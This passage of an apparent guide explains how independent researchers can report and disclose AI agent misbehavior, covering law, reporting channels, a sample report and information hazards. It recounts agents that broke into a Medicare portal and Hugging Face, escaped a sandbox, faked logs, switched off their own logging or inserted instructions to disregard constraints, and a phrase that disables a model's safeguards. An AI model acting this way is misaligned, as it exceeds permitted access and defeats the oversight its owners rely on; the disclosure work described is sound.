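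The builder should keep the full transcripts, the instructions, the code that connects the model to its tools, the exact model version, and, if they have them, the weights (the model's trained parameters). Someone whose agent runs on a commercial model can't save the weights, so they should rerun the important tests before the provider retires that version. The transcripts may contain other people's data and the weights may be dangerous, so an encrypted offline drive is a better place for them than a public code repository.

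The builder has to tell whoever the system affected. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. That user would almost certainly notice, but a friend whose server lost a week of logs might not. A useful message gives the dates, what the agent could reach, what it is known to have done, and what the recipient should do now, such as changing a password. It doesn't need to explain whether or why the agent was deceptive.

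If the original model shows the same fault, the provider needs a report as well. OpenAI's outbound policy is a decent template. Reports under it typically include the likely impact, the affected versions, steps to reproduce the flaw and, where feasible, a packaged copy of the test environment. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* invites encrypted reports of security incidents but requires people to share the information "unconditionally". A researcher can presumably still mention a planned publication date, as Project Zero recommends, but can't make sharing the details conditional on the company agreeing to that date.

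### How OpenAI disclosed its own agents' behavior

OpenAI is in the same position as a hobbyist when it finds a problem in its own agents. It disclosed several incidents late, despite having far more staff and money.

On 4 September 2026, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such behavior and published them on 16 September, along with six cases, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

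All six came from unreleased research models or training runs. In one, Constantin writes, a model added unauthorized instructions to summaries of its own work, including some to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. A hobbyist might find this sort of behavior at home, and it is encouraging that a company now publishes it. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. Forlini reports that most dated from May or June, and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

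The case that caused the most trouble was in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

- **19 June:** An internal agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieves both public and non-public data.
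- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody notices the message that day.
- **11 September:** Staff find it in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
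- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to email the portal's owner. The first delay is partly excusable because OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs. The second is harder to explain, though OpenAI may have needed part of that time to work out what the agent had done.

The email explained how the model had got in and what it had read, stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Even with this information, the agency needed five days to confirm the problem. An unknown programmer who writes to a similar inbox should expect to wait longer and also telephone or find a named person in the security team.

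OpenAI disclosed much faster in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it concluded that its agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July. It isn't clear why the Medicare case went so differently. One possible reason is that the Hugging Face break-in seems to have been known already, just as the wiki posts were public before OpenAI acknowledged them, whereas nobody in Canberra was asking about the portal.

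Hobbyists will rarely have anyone asking them to disclose a finding, so they have to take the initiative themselves. But someone with one agent and 20 runs can read every log in an evening, and doesn't need a committee's approval before writing to the person whose server the agent got into.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules, and they require very little of a typical independent researcher. Its AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, unless the testing is in real-world conditions. A programmer who studies an agent in a sealed test environment is outside the Act. Using the same agent every day to tidy a server probably isn't research, but the Act imposes few duties on makers of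 systems outside its high-risk categories.

A person who modifies someone else's general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, can also become a "provider" under the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Providers must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

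The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, so the lowest possible threshold for a modification is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²². The same figure applies when the person modifying the model can't find out how much computing the original took. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

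A good gaming card might manage 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so it would need more than ten years to reach even the lowest threshold. Renting data-center processors would be faster and would cost very roughly $50,000. Anyone who crossed the relevant threshold would have to document only the modification, unless the original was a systemic-risk model. In that case, they would also have to notify the Commission and meet heavier safety duties.

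The student with the recipe model is therefore almost certainly not a provider. But the threshold is based on the amount of computing used, which is a poor guide to danger because a short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount.

It is less clear whether giving a model away counts as placing it on the market. The guidelines include uploads to a public repository, but the Act's definition also requires a commercial activity, which a hobbyist may not have.

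Reporting deadlines apply to much larger developers. Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these reports go to authorities, not the public, and that the code doesn't clearly cover misbehavior that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm. It therefore wouldn't clearly cover the agent that switched off its log, even if a large company had made it. California also has a reporting law, but it applies to developers of very large models.

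Laws that aren't specific to AI may matter more. If the agent exposed other people's personal data, EU data protection law can require the builder to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, although purely personal or household activity is exempt. Unauthorized access to a computer is a crime in most countries. Many of these offenses depend on what a person knew or intended, so it is unclear how they apply when an agent broke in without being instructed to.

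Australia's government wants to remove some of that uncertainty. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". A government review also suggested a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model they developed. Cybersecurity minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposals target companies and aren't yet law.

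A builder whose agent has entered someone else's system should get legal advice quickly, because the message to the owner may amount to an admission. The owner still needs to be told soon, and a short factual message about what happened and what to secure will usually help more than a full account a month later.

### What safe-harbor promises cover

A safe-harbor promise is a company's commitment not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. In an answer in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI writes that it permits and encourages "responsible red teaming" by good-faith security researchers through its bug bounty program. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a bug bounty pays people for reporting them.

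Bug bounties were designed for finding ways into a company's servers. Such a program may exclude model misbehavior or cover only certain kinds, so it's worth reading the rules before testing. A company can also close a tester's account without breaking a promise not to sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, who later led the *FLARE-AI* survey, and other researchers asked AI companies to protect good-faith testers from both lawsuits and account suspension.

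These promises matter less for a home-built system than they might seem to. A student who runs an open-weight model on a home computer isn't accessing anyone else's servers and needs no permission to test it there, though the model's license may restrict what they do with it. A programmer whose agent runs on a commercial model is subject to the provider's rules. An automated filter could mistake deliberately provoking the agent into deception a hundred times for abuse, so it is sensible to ask the provider first and to keep copies of the logs outside the account.

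No AI company can give permission on behalf of anyone else. If the programmer's agent uses a leaked key to enter a hospital's server, the model provider's safe harbor doesn't protect the programmer, who has to deal with the hospital.

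## Who will take a risk report from someone without an affiliation?

If a stranger's agent breaks into a server, the server's owner has a strong reason to read a report about it, but most other people who might receive a risk report have less reason to read one. Several organizations accept reports from the public, and three US states have passed laws that require a public reporting channel. Most of these routes cover only a narrow kind of finding, and few promise a reply, so it helps to know which one fits before writing the report.

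None of them handles emergencies. If an agent is still damaging someone's systems and its builder can't stop it, the people to call are the owner of those systems, the company hosting the machine and, if anyone could get hurt, the police.

### The company that made the model

If a fault comes from the commercial model a system is built on, the model's provider is the natural first place to report it because the provider can change the model. The large companies' reporting systems cover only their own products, so a programmer whose home-built agent misbehaves can use them only if the commercial model seems to be the cause. The programmer needs to show that the behavior remains after removing their own code and instructions.

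A large company usually has separate channels for different kinds of reports. The security team handles reports of ways to break into the company's servers or other people's accounts. Complaints about a model's behavior often go to a separate address or a feedback form, and a bug bounty pays only for the kinds of flaw on its list. OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, excluded problems with the content of the model's answers. Google's bounty for its AI products, launched in October 2025, offered money for attacks that make a product take harmful actions in a user's account, but directed reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to the feedback button. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per jailbreak in 2024, but only to testers it had invited.

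Companies change these rules often, so the current page is more reliable than these examples. A report sent to the wrong inbox may get an automatic rejection regardless of its merits. Bounty rules also commonly forbid the finder to publish without the company's permission, so anyone who might want to publish should check the rules before submitting.

Of the ways to report to a company, bounty programs have the best evidence of getting replies, because some of the platforms that host them publish each company's typical response time. Those times are mostly for ordinary security bugs, so a report that a model seems deceptive may well take longer or get no answer.

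Small providers of open-weight models may have no security contact. Many publish on Hugging Face, where each model's discussion page is public, so the student with the recipe model shouldn't post the odd phrase there. A post asking for a private contact is safe enough if it doesn't describe the fault. Some providers also keep their code on GitHub, which lets a project's owners accept private vulnerability reports.

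### California's public portal

California has the most developed official route. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to run a reporting mechanism for AI developers and for any "member of the public". The law doesn't limit reporting to Californians or to people with credentials. Cal OES links to the portal from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where it invites both groups to submit reports confidentially.

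A report has to include four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a frontier model

The second item is the difficult one, because "critical safety incident" has a strict legal definition. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
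2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model kills or injures someone.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's handling of such a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight,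 or evading the control of its developer or user.

**Confidentiality** is fairly strong. Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't get one through a records request. Cal OES and the state's attorney general may still pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first weigh any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. The exemption covers reports "of a critical safety incident", so it may not protect a report about something that falls short of that definition. Researchers should leave dangerous details out of the form.

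Members of the public who send in a report may not get a reply. Cal OES "shall review" reports from frontier developers but only "may review" those from the public, and the law gives members of the public no right to an acknowledgment. By contrast, a large developer must send monthly updates to any safety employee who uses its internal reporting process.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, gives that day as the first due date. The summary should give outsiders their first official picture of how the system works, but it may reveal little about reports from the public, since it will leave out those that Cal OES never reviews. The news organization CalMatters points out that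 the summary won't identify the models involved either.

### Why a home-built system rarely qualifies

The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes nearly everything that one person could train. A good gaming card would need about 30,000 years to perform that many. Most models that run at home also fall far below the threshold. Training takes very roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments needed about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold.

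The count includes the original training run as well as fine-tuning and any other later changes, so a modified copy of a large enough open-weight model could still be a frontier model, however little computing the modification took. The person who modified it probably wouldn't be a frontier developer, because the law defines one as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing to train the model.

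An agent built on a leading commercial model may pass the computing test too, but it would usually fail the others. Suppose the programmer whose agent switched off its own log tries to fill in California's form. The programmer could easily give the date and describe the incident, but would have trouble explaining why it qualifies. Nobody died or was injured and no disaster happened, which rules out three of the four kinds of event the law covers. The fourth is deception of the *frontier developer*, the company that trained the model, but this agent hid its actions from the programmer. Even if it had also deceived that company, the programmer would need to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes.

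The definitions have excluded much more serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Around 700 agents took part in the attack and some faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later said the law isn't meant to require a report each time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident. Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the German wiki incident either.

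KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons for the Hugging Face result: the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording is slightly broader than that. The deception category doesn't require an injury, and its exception applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test measured hacking, so someone could argue that faking logs fell outside the exception. They would still have to prove that the deception increased catastrophic risk, and California's officials evidently weren't persuaded that any of the categories applied.

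An independent researcher has no duty to use the portal, and the law's fines apply only to large developers. The portal is worth using for evidence that a frontier model has injured someone, or that it has deceived its developer in a way that could lead to a disaster. Reporting a missing log in a home-built agent would probably waste everyone's time.

This could change. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November that include expanding incident reporting. The recommendations aren't law. California bills ordinarily take effect the January after they pass (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so one passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028 unless lawmakers voted to treat it as urgent. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*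 page describes a separate review of what "frontier" should mean, for which the state wants views from groups including the open-source community. The department plans to publish the responses with the senders' names, so the review isn't suitable for confidential findings.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that how the state will sort incident reports is also still undecided. Its recommendation that governments get enough information about serious incidents is sensible, but a broader definition would also bring in more weak reports. Hobbyists might gain the right to submit reports, but without more staff those reports might go unread.

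### New York and Illinois

Two other states are about to open similar channels. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list the same four items for public reports. As in California, officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

| State | Who receives reports | Public channel required from | First annual summary due | Developers must report within |
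|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 15 days |
| New York | The state office that administers the law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 | 72 hours |

The Illinois start date comes from BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. Illinois also adopted essentially the same definitions as California, so a home-built agent that doesn't qualify in California won't qualify in Illinois either. Sending the same weak report to all three states would triple the work for no benefit.

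For hobbyists, the more useful part of these laws may be the contact requirement. Under SB 53, a frontier developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a way for "a natural person" to communicate with the company. Illinois has the same rule. The contact should appear in the model's transparency report, which may be part of a longer document called a system card or model card. The company doesn't have to reply, but the student with an inherited fault in a very large model has somewhere to report it.

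### CERT/CC and public incident databases

CERT/CC takes reports from individuals and is most useful when a provider doesn't answer or when the same fault affects several providers. A script that reproduces the problem makes it much easier for staff to verify the report. CERT/CC expects the finding to be a flaw in a product that somebody supplies to others, so a private agent with one user doesn't fit.

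In April 2025, CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots, and credited the two people who had found them. This is modest evidence that CERT/CC will handle an individual's report of a fault in AI models. However, both jailbreaks were easy to demonstrate, and a model's subtle tendency to conceal things may not be.

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, accepts submissions from anyone. Editors review them and publish entries about harms or near harms involving an AI system, mostly based on news stories or other public accounts. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. Neither can fix a model, and neither is suitable for confidential evidence. They're useful once the facts are public and a researcher wants others to be able to find and count the incident.

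### European, British and American government bodies

In November 2025 the European Commission opened a tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the providers of general-purpose models. People can file reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously, which makes the tool better suited to a sensitive report than an ordinary email. But it is mainly for people with a professional connection to a model provider, and it concerns breaches of the law, so a report that an agent deceived the researcher running it would not qualify by itself.

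Outsiders have two other routes under the Act. Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces much of the Act in an EU country. A company or person who supplies an AI system built on someone else's general-purpose model can also complain to the AI Office about that model's provider. The complaint must set out the facts and identify the rules involved. Someone running an agent only for themselves may not count as a supplier, so the national authority is usually the safer choice.

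The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ people who could understand a technical finding. They spend much of their time testing advanced models, mostly under agreements with the companies that make them. A private researcher can write to either, but shouldn't count on a reply from their busy staff. Writing to them makes most sense when a finding could affect many models or has implications for national security, and when a short first message can explain why it matters without revealing the method.

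### Services that help only employees

A hobbyist who searches for "AI whistleblower" will find services that look suitable but are meant for workers. Whistleblower protection mainly stops employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing. An independent researcher has no employer who could punish them for reporting, and is more likely to worry about losing an account or getting a letter from a company's lawyers.

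The new protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Other employees still have the state's older, general protections, but neither set helps someone who tests models at home. The state hotline that SB 53 mentions is also for covered employees. Illinois protects the same narrow group.

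European law is somewhat broader, since its whistleblower rules can protect contractors, volunteers and trainees as well as staff, but the person must still have learned about the problem through work. Private support groups such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative also concentrate on insiders at AI companies. An independent researcher whose finding comes from past contract work for a laboratory should ask one of these groups for advice before sending anything, and should reread any confidentiality agreement they signed.

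### Asking one person privately

Formal reporting routes work badly for a dangerous method, because a method isn't an incident and a detailed written report could spread. The usual informal advice is to talk to one knowledgeable and discreet person first.

This has worked in biosecurity, where people have worried about information hazards for longer. A pseudonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum, "more better", asked how to raise questions that might themselves be hazardous. A member of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered to help and shared a short contact form that people could use anonymously. He asked them to leave out sensitive details, because he could arrange a phone call or another more secure way to talk. Another commenter agreed that this was much better than writing up the concern, especially in public, but admitted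 that it wouldn't scale to many inquiries.

One staff member offered the form under the funder's old name, so anyone who finds the link should confirm that he still reads submissions. The form was also meant for biosecurity, and an AI finding belongs there only if it involves biology, such as evidence that a model gives unusually good help with a pathogen.

There was once a closer equivalent for AI. Someone alarmed by a paper on a new AI method that ran on ordinary computers asked online whom to tell, though they later decided the paper was minor. One reply pointed to a form for reaching an "AGI risk landscape watch team" through the effective altruism community's health team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities.) The team was still being set up, and it is unclear whether anybody monitors the form now. Its address still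 turns up in old discussions, so a worried researcher could easily send it a sensitive message that nobody reads.

Someone who has published on the relevant kind of failure is a better recipient than someone famous, and a PhD student often has more time than a professor. Ideally, the recipient also has no obvious use for the method in the report. A researcher at an AI company may be able to judge a new training technique well, but their employer could profit from it.

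A report that leaves out the details is hard to distinguish from the many worthless messages that begin "I have found something dangerous but can't say what." The hobbyist with the cheap training trick could offer a blind test instead. The expert sends 20 tasks that the hobbyist hasn't seen. The hobbyist runs the original model and the modified one on all 20, and returns the outputs without saying which model produced which. If the expert can pick out the modified model's outputs because they are clearly better, the claim is worth a phone call, and the expert has learned nothing about how the trick works. Someone could still cheat by secretly using a stronger model for half of the answers, but running a few of the tasks live on a video call would make that harder.

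### A model report

Suppose that the student with the recipe model has checked the original download and found the same fault. The student writes to the provider, an invented company called Larkspur AI:

> **Subject:** A short phrase disables the safeguards in Larkspur-8B version 1.2
>
> **Date:** 7 December 2026
>
> **Claim.** Adding one short phrase to a harmful request usually makes Larkspur-8B answer it. I noticed this in a copy I had fine-tuned, but your original download does it too.
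>
> **Evidence.** I tried 50 harmful requests on the original download. It answered 1 of them without the phrase, 2 with a random phrase of the same length, and 46 with the phrase. Another company's model of similar size answered none of the 50 with the phrase. I read all 200 responses. A friend graded 40 of them without knowing which test they came from, and disagreed with me about one.
>
> **How to reproduce it.** The script at the end of this email is plain text. It downloads both models, runs the four tests and saves every response for you to grade. The tests take about ten minutes on a gaming graphics card once the models have downloaded. You will need the phrase and the list of requests, which I can send separately.
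>
> **What I don't know.** I haven't tested your other models. I can't tell whether somebody planted the phrase or whether it is an accident of training.
>
> **What I have left out.** This email doesn't contain the phrase, the requests or the responses. Nobody else has the phrase, including the friend who graded the responses.
>
> **What I'm asking for.** Please send me the name and public encryption key of someone who can run the test. I would also like to know which other versions have the fault.
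>
> **Follow-up.** I will write again on 21 December. If I still can't reach anyone by 11 January, I will ask CERT/CC for help.
>
> [Name, email address and telephone number]

The student includes the test with a random phrase because any strange text might confuse a small model into answering. The test on the other company's model helps show where to send the report. If the phrase had worked there too, the fault would probably not be Larkspur's alone, and CERT/CC would have been a better first choice. The student puts the script in the body of the email because security teams are wary of attachments from strangers.

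Withholding the phrase means the provider has to exchange an extra round of messages. The student could reasonably include it in the first message if the company publishes an encryption key or has a secure form, but an ordinary support inbox may be open to dozens of employees and contractors. Once the provider has given a name and a key, the second message should contain everything needed to run the test. The provider shouldn't have to bargain for the phrase, and some companies' policies don't allow conditions.

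A report like this one also takes much less time to check, so even a tired employee might try it. If a thousand reports each came with a working ten-minute test, running them all would take around 170 hours instead of 2,000. The real saving is smaller because the recipient still has to read the responses and decide whether the fault matters.

The follow-up date mainly helps the student. People forget, and the first message may have gone to a spam folder or to somebody who has left the company. A polite second message two weeks later is normal, but five messages in two days, each explaining at greater length why the finding matters, will make a sound report look unreliable.

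### Which route fits which finding

| Finding | Write first to | If that fails | Poor choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home-built system misbehaved, and nobody else is exposed | A competent friend who can check it | A researcher who studies that kind of failure | State portals, CERT/CC |
| A home-built system affected someone else's machine or data | The owner | The hosting company; police if the danger is serious | Incident databases |
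| An upstream model has the same fault | The model's provider | CERT/CC | The model's public discussion page |
| A frontier model injured someone, or deceived its developer in a way that raises the risk of a disaster | The provider and California's portal | New York's and Illinois's channels, from January 2027 | An informal contact form |
| A provider seems to be breaking the EU's AI Act | A national market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for people with a professional connection | A lawyer who knows the Act | CERT/CC |
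| A dangerous method | One discreet expert, without the details | A second expert, or a government AI institute | Any public form or database |
| An incident that is already public | The AI Incident Database | Another public incident collection | A confidential portal |
| A general argument | People who already debate the subject | A wider public discussion | Security inboxes, state portals |

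## Should the finding be published at all?

Publishing a finding tells everyone at once and can't be undone, while a private report can go to one person first and to others later. Most findings are still safe to publish. The programmer whose agent switched off its own log can describe the incident in full, because the description wouldn't help anyone do much harm. The retired engineer's argument that AI must learn to deceive is also harmless. The student can publish the phrase that disables the recipe model's safeguards once few people still run the faulty version.

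Deciding whether to publish is hard when a hobbyist finds a cheap training trick that lets small models work unsupervised for twice as long and that no provider can patch.

### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from true information. A training trick that doesn't work can waste people's time, but it can't make anyone's model more dangerous. So the researcher should find out whether the trick works before worrying about who might use it.

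Bostrom lists about 30 types of hazard, and these matter most here:

- **Data hazard.** Specific details create the risk, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The hobbyist's code and training settings would be details of this kind.
- **Idea hazard.** The general idea is enough, because a capable person can work out the rest. Sometimes it helps just to know that a thing is possible. A developer who hears that some cheap change in training doubles a small model's working time knows that it is worth looking for one.
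- **Attention hazard.** The information is already public, but someone points to it. A person who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and a post about the most dangerous one saves them the search.

So the fact that something is already public doesn't fully justify repeating it. But almost any discussion of AI draws attention to something, and a person who took this hazard too seriously could say almost nothing about AI. Bostrom himself thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger.

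Attempts to hide information can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The hobbyist could easily make a similar mistake by announcing on social media that they have a dangerous training method and won't share it. That would tell capable people what to look for without letting anyone check the claim. It would also make the hobbyist look like a crank. Bostrom notes that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract cranks, so announcements like this can drive away people who could assess a real finding.

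### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 people have each found the same training trick, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Nineteen keep quiet, but one misjudges the danger and posts the code, so the trick becomes public anyway. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the person who most overrates its value decides for all of them.

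If each of N people independently has a chance p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 20 people and a 5% chance each, the chance that everyone keeps quiet is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance that somebody publishes.

| Chance that each person wrongly publishes | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
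|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Nobody in this example has to be selfish or unusually rash. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person estimates the value of acting and is as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action is worthwhile. With five people, there is about a 58% chance that someone goes ahead. If the five averaged their estimates instead, they would wrongly go ahead only about 1% of the time.

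The paper's real examples include *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published their explanation in the late 1970s. Only four governments were thought to know the secret, and each had chosen to keep it. Bostrom and colleagues aren't sure that publication did harm. They are surer that Thomas Austin did harm by releasing European rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

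Independent researchers can't put reliable numbers into the formula because they rarely know how many others have found the same thing. The decisions also may not be independent. If all 20 people reason the same way, the chance that somebody publishes is closer to 5% than to 64%. But a shared influence can also make everyone's judgment worse. If all 20 have discussed the decision with a flattering chatbot and each now has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, publication is almost certain unless their errors overlap heavily.

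### Remedies, and the curse in reverse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They suggest several ways to follow it.

The people involved can share their evidence and discuss it. This would be the best remedy if the hobbyist knew who the other 19 were. Discussion also has a problem when the dispute is about whether to share information, because it spreads the information that some of them want to contain.

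A hobbyist who can't find the other people who know about the trick can still adjust their own judgment. A decision to publish only makes a difference if everyone else has decided against it, so the hobbyist should estimate the trick's true value on the assumption that they are the most optimistic person who knows about it. Sensible bidders at an auction bid below their own estimates for the same reason, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated most. In one worked example, two people should each act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four people the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this calculation properly, but a rough version is easy enough. The hobbyist should not publish something risky if the benefits seem only slightly larger than the harms.

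The last remedy is to follow the group's law, custom or vote, even when one privately disagrees with it. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February. Independent AI researchers have no such body to defer to, but they can imagine a vote among the people able to publish the finding, and publish only if they think most would approve.

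It isn't obvious who should get a vote. Machine learning researchers publish most things by habit, so a hypothetical vote among them would probably favor publishing the training trick. A vote among everyone the trick might affect could go the other way. Bostrom and colleagues see arguments for polling either group and don't choose between them.

They also discuss the awkward case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Their replies include that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by moving them toward the right amount of dissent. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is a blunter response, and it observes that people tend to bring up the curse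 when they want to stop somebody else from acting. That is a fair warning about how people use the argument, but it doesn't change the arithmetic behind the curse.

The curse also applies in reverse, when any one person can block something useful. If a harmless and valuable paper needs approval from 20 people, each with a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 64% chance that someone blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. So a careful researcher shouldn't promise a veto to everyone they consult.

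A researcher who alone knows about a danger doesn't face either form of the curse. They face the ordinary risk of being wrong, but if they wrongly keep quiet, nobody else can disclose the danger.

### Policies that organizations have written down

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) partly so that others could copy and improve it. The policy covered information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Conjecture labelled every project secret (only named individuals could know about it), private (only certain groups could) or public (anyone could). Each secret or private project had a document listing who knew about it and what they could tell others.

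Connor Leahy, the coordinator, had access to all of these projects and settled disputes. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to give a good reason if he refused. A private project could become public only if all of its members agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. This guards well against one rash member, but it also lets one mistaken member block a safe paper. If a project has ten members, each with a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that a safe paper stays unpublished.

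Conjecture also restricted secrets inside the company because, as with the unilateralist's curse, the risk grows with the number of people involved. If each of 30 employees independently has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% each, it is about 74%.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that it is hard to predict where a basic insight will lead. Some insights are like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes calculations more reliable but never faster. Others are like probability theory. Someone can write a program that recognizes cats without thinking much about probability,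 but the field that produced such programs grew out of probability theory.

MIRI's other main reason was psychological. Its researchers had been avoiding whole lines of thought that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely once they knew their ideas would stay private, because they could explore an idea before worrying about its consequences.

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks: less feedback from outsiders, more trouble judging possible recruits, and less information for donors. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the policy useful if only because it would produce data on what happens when an organization adopts one like it.

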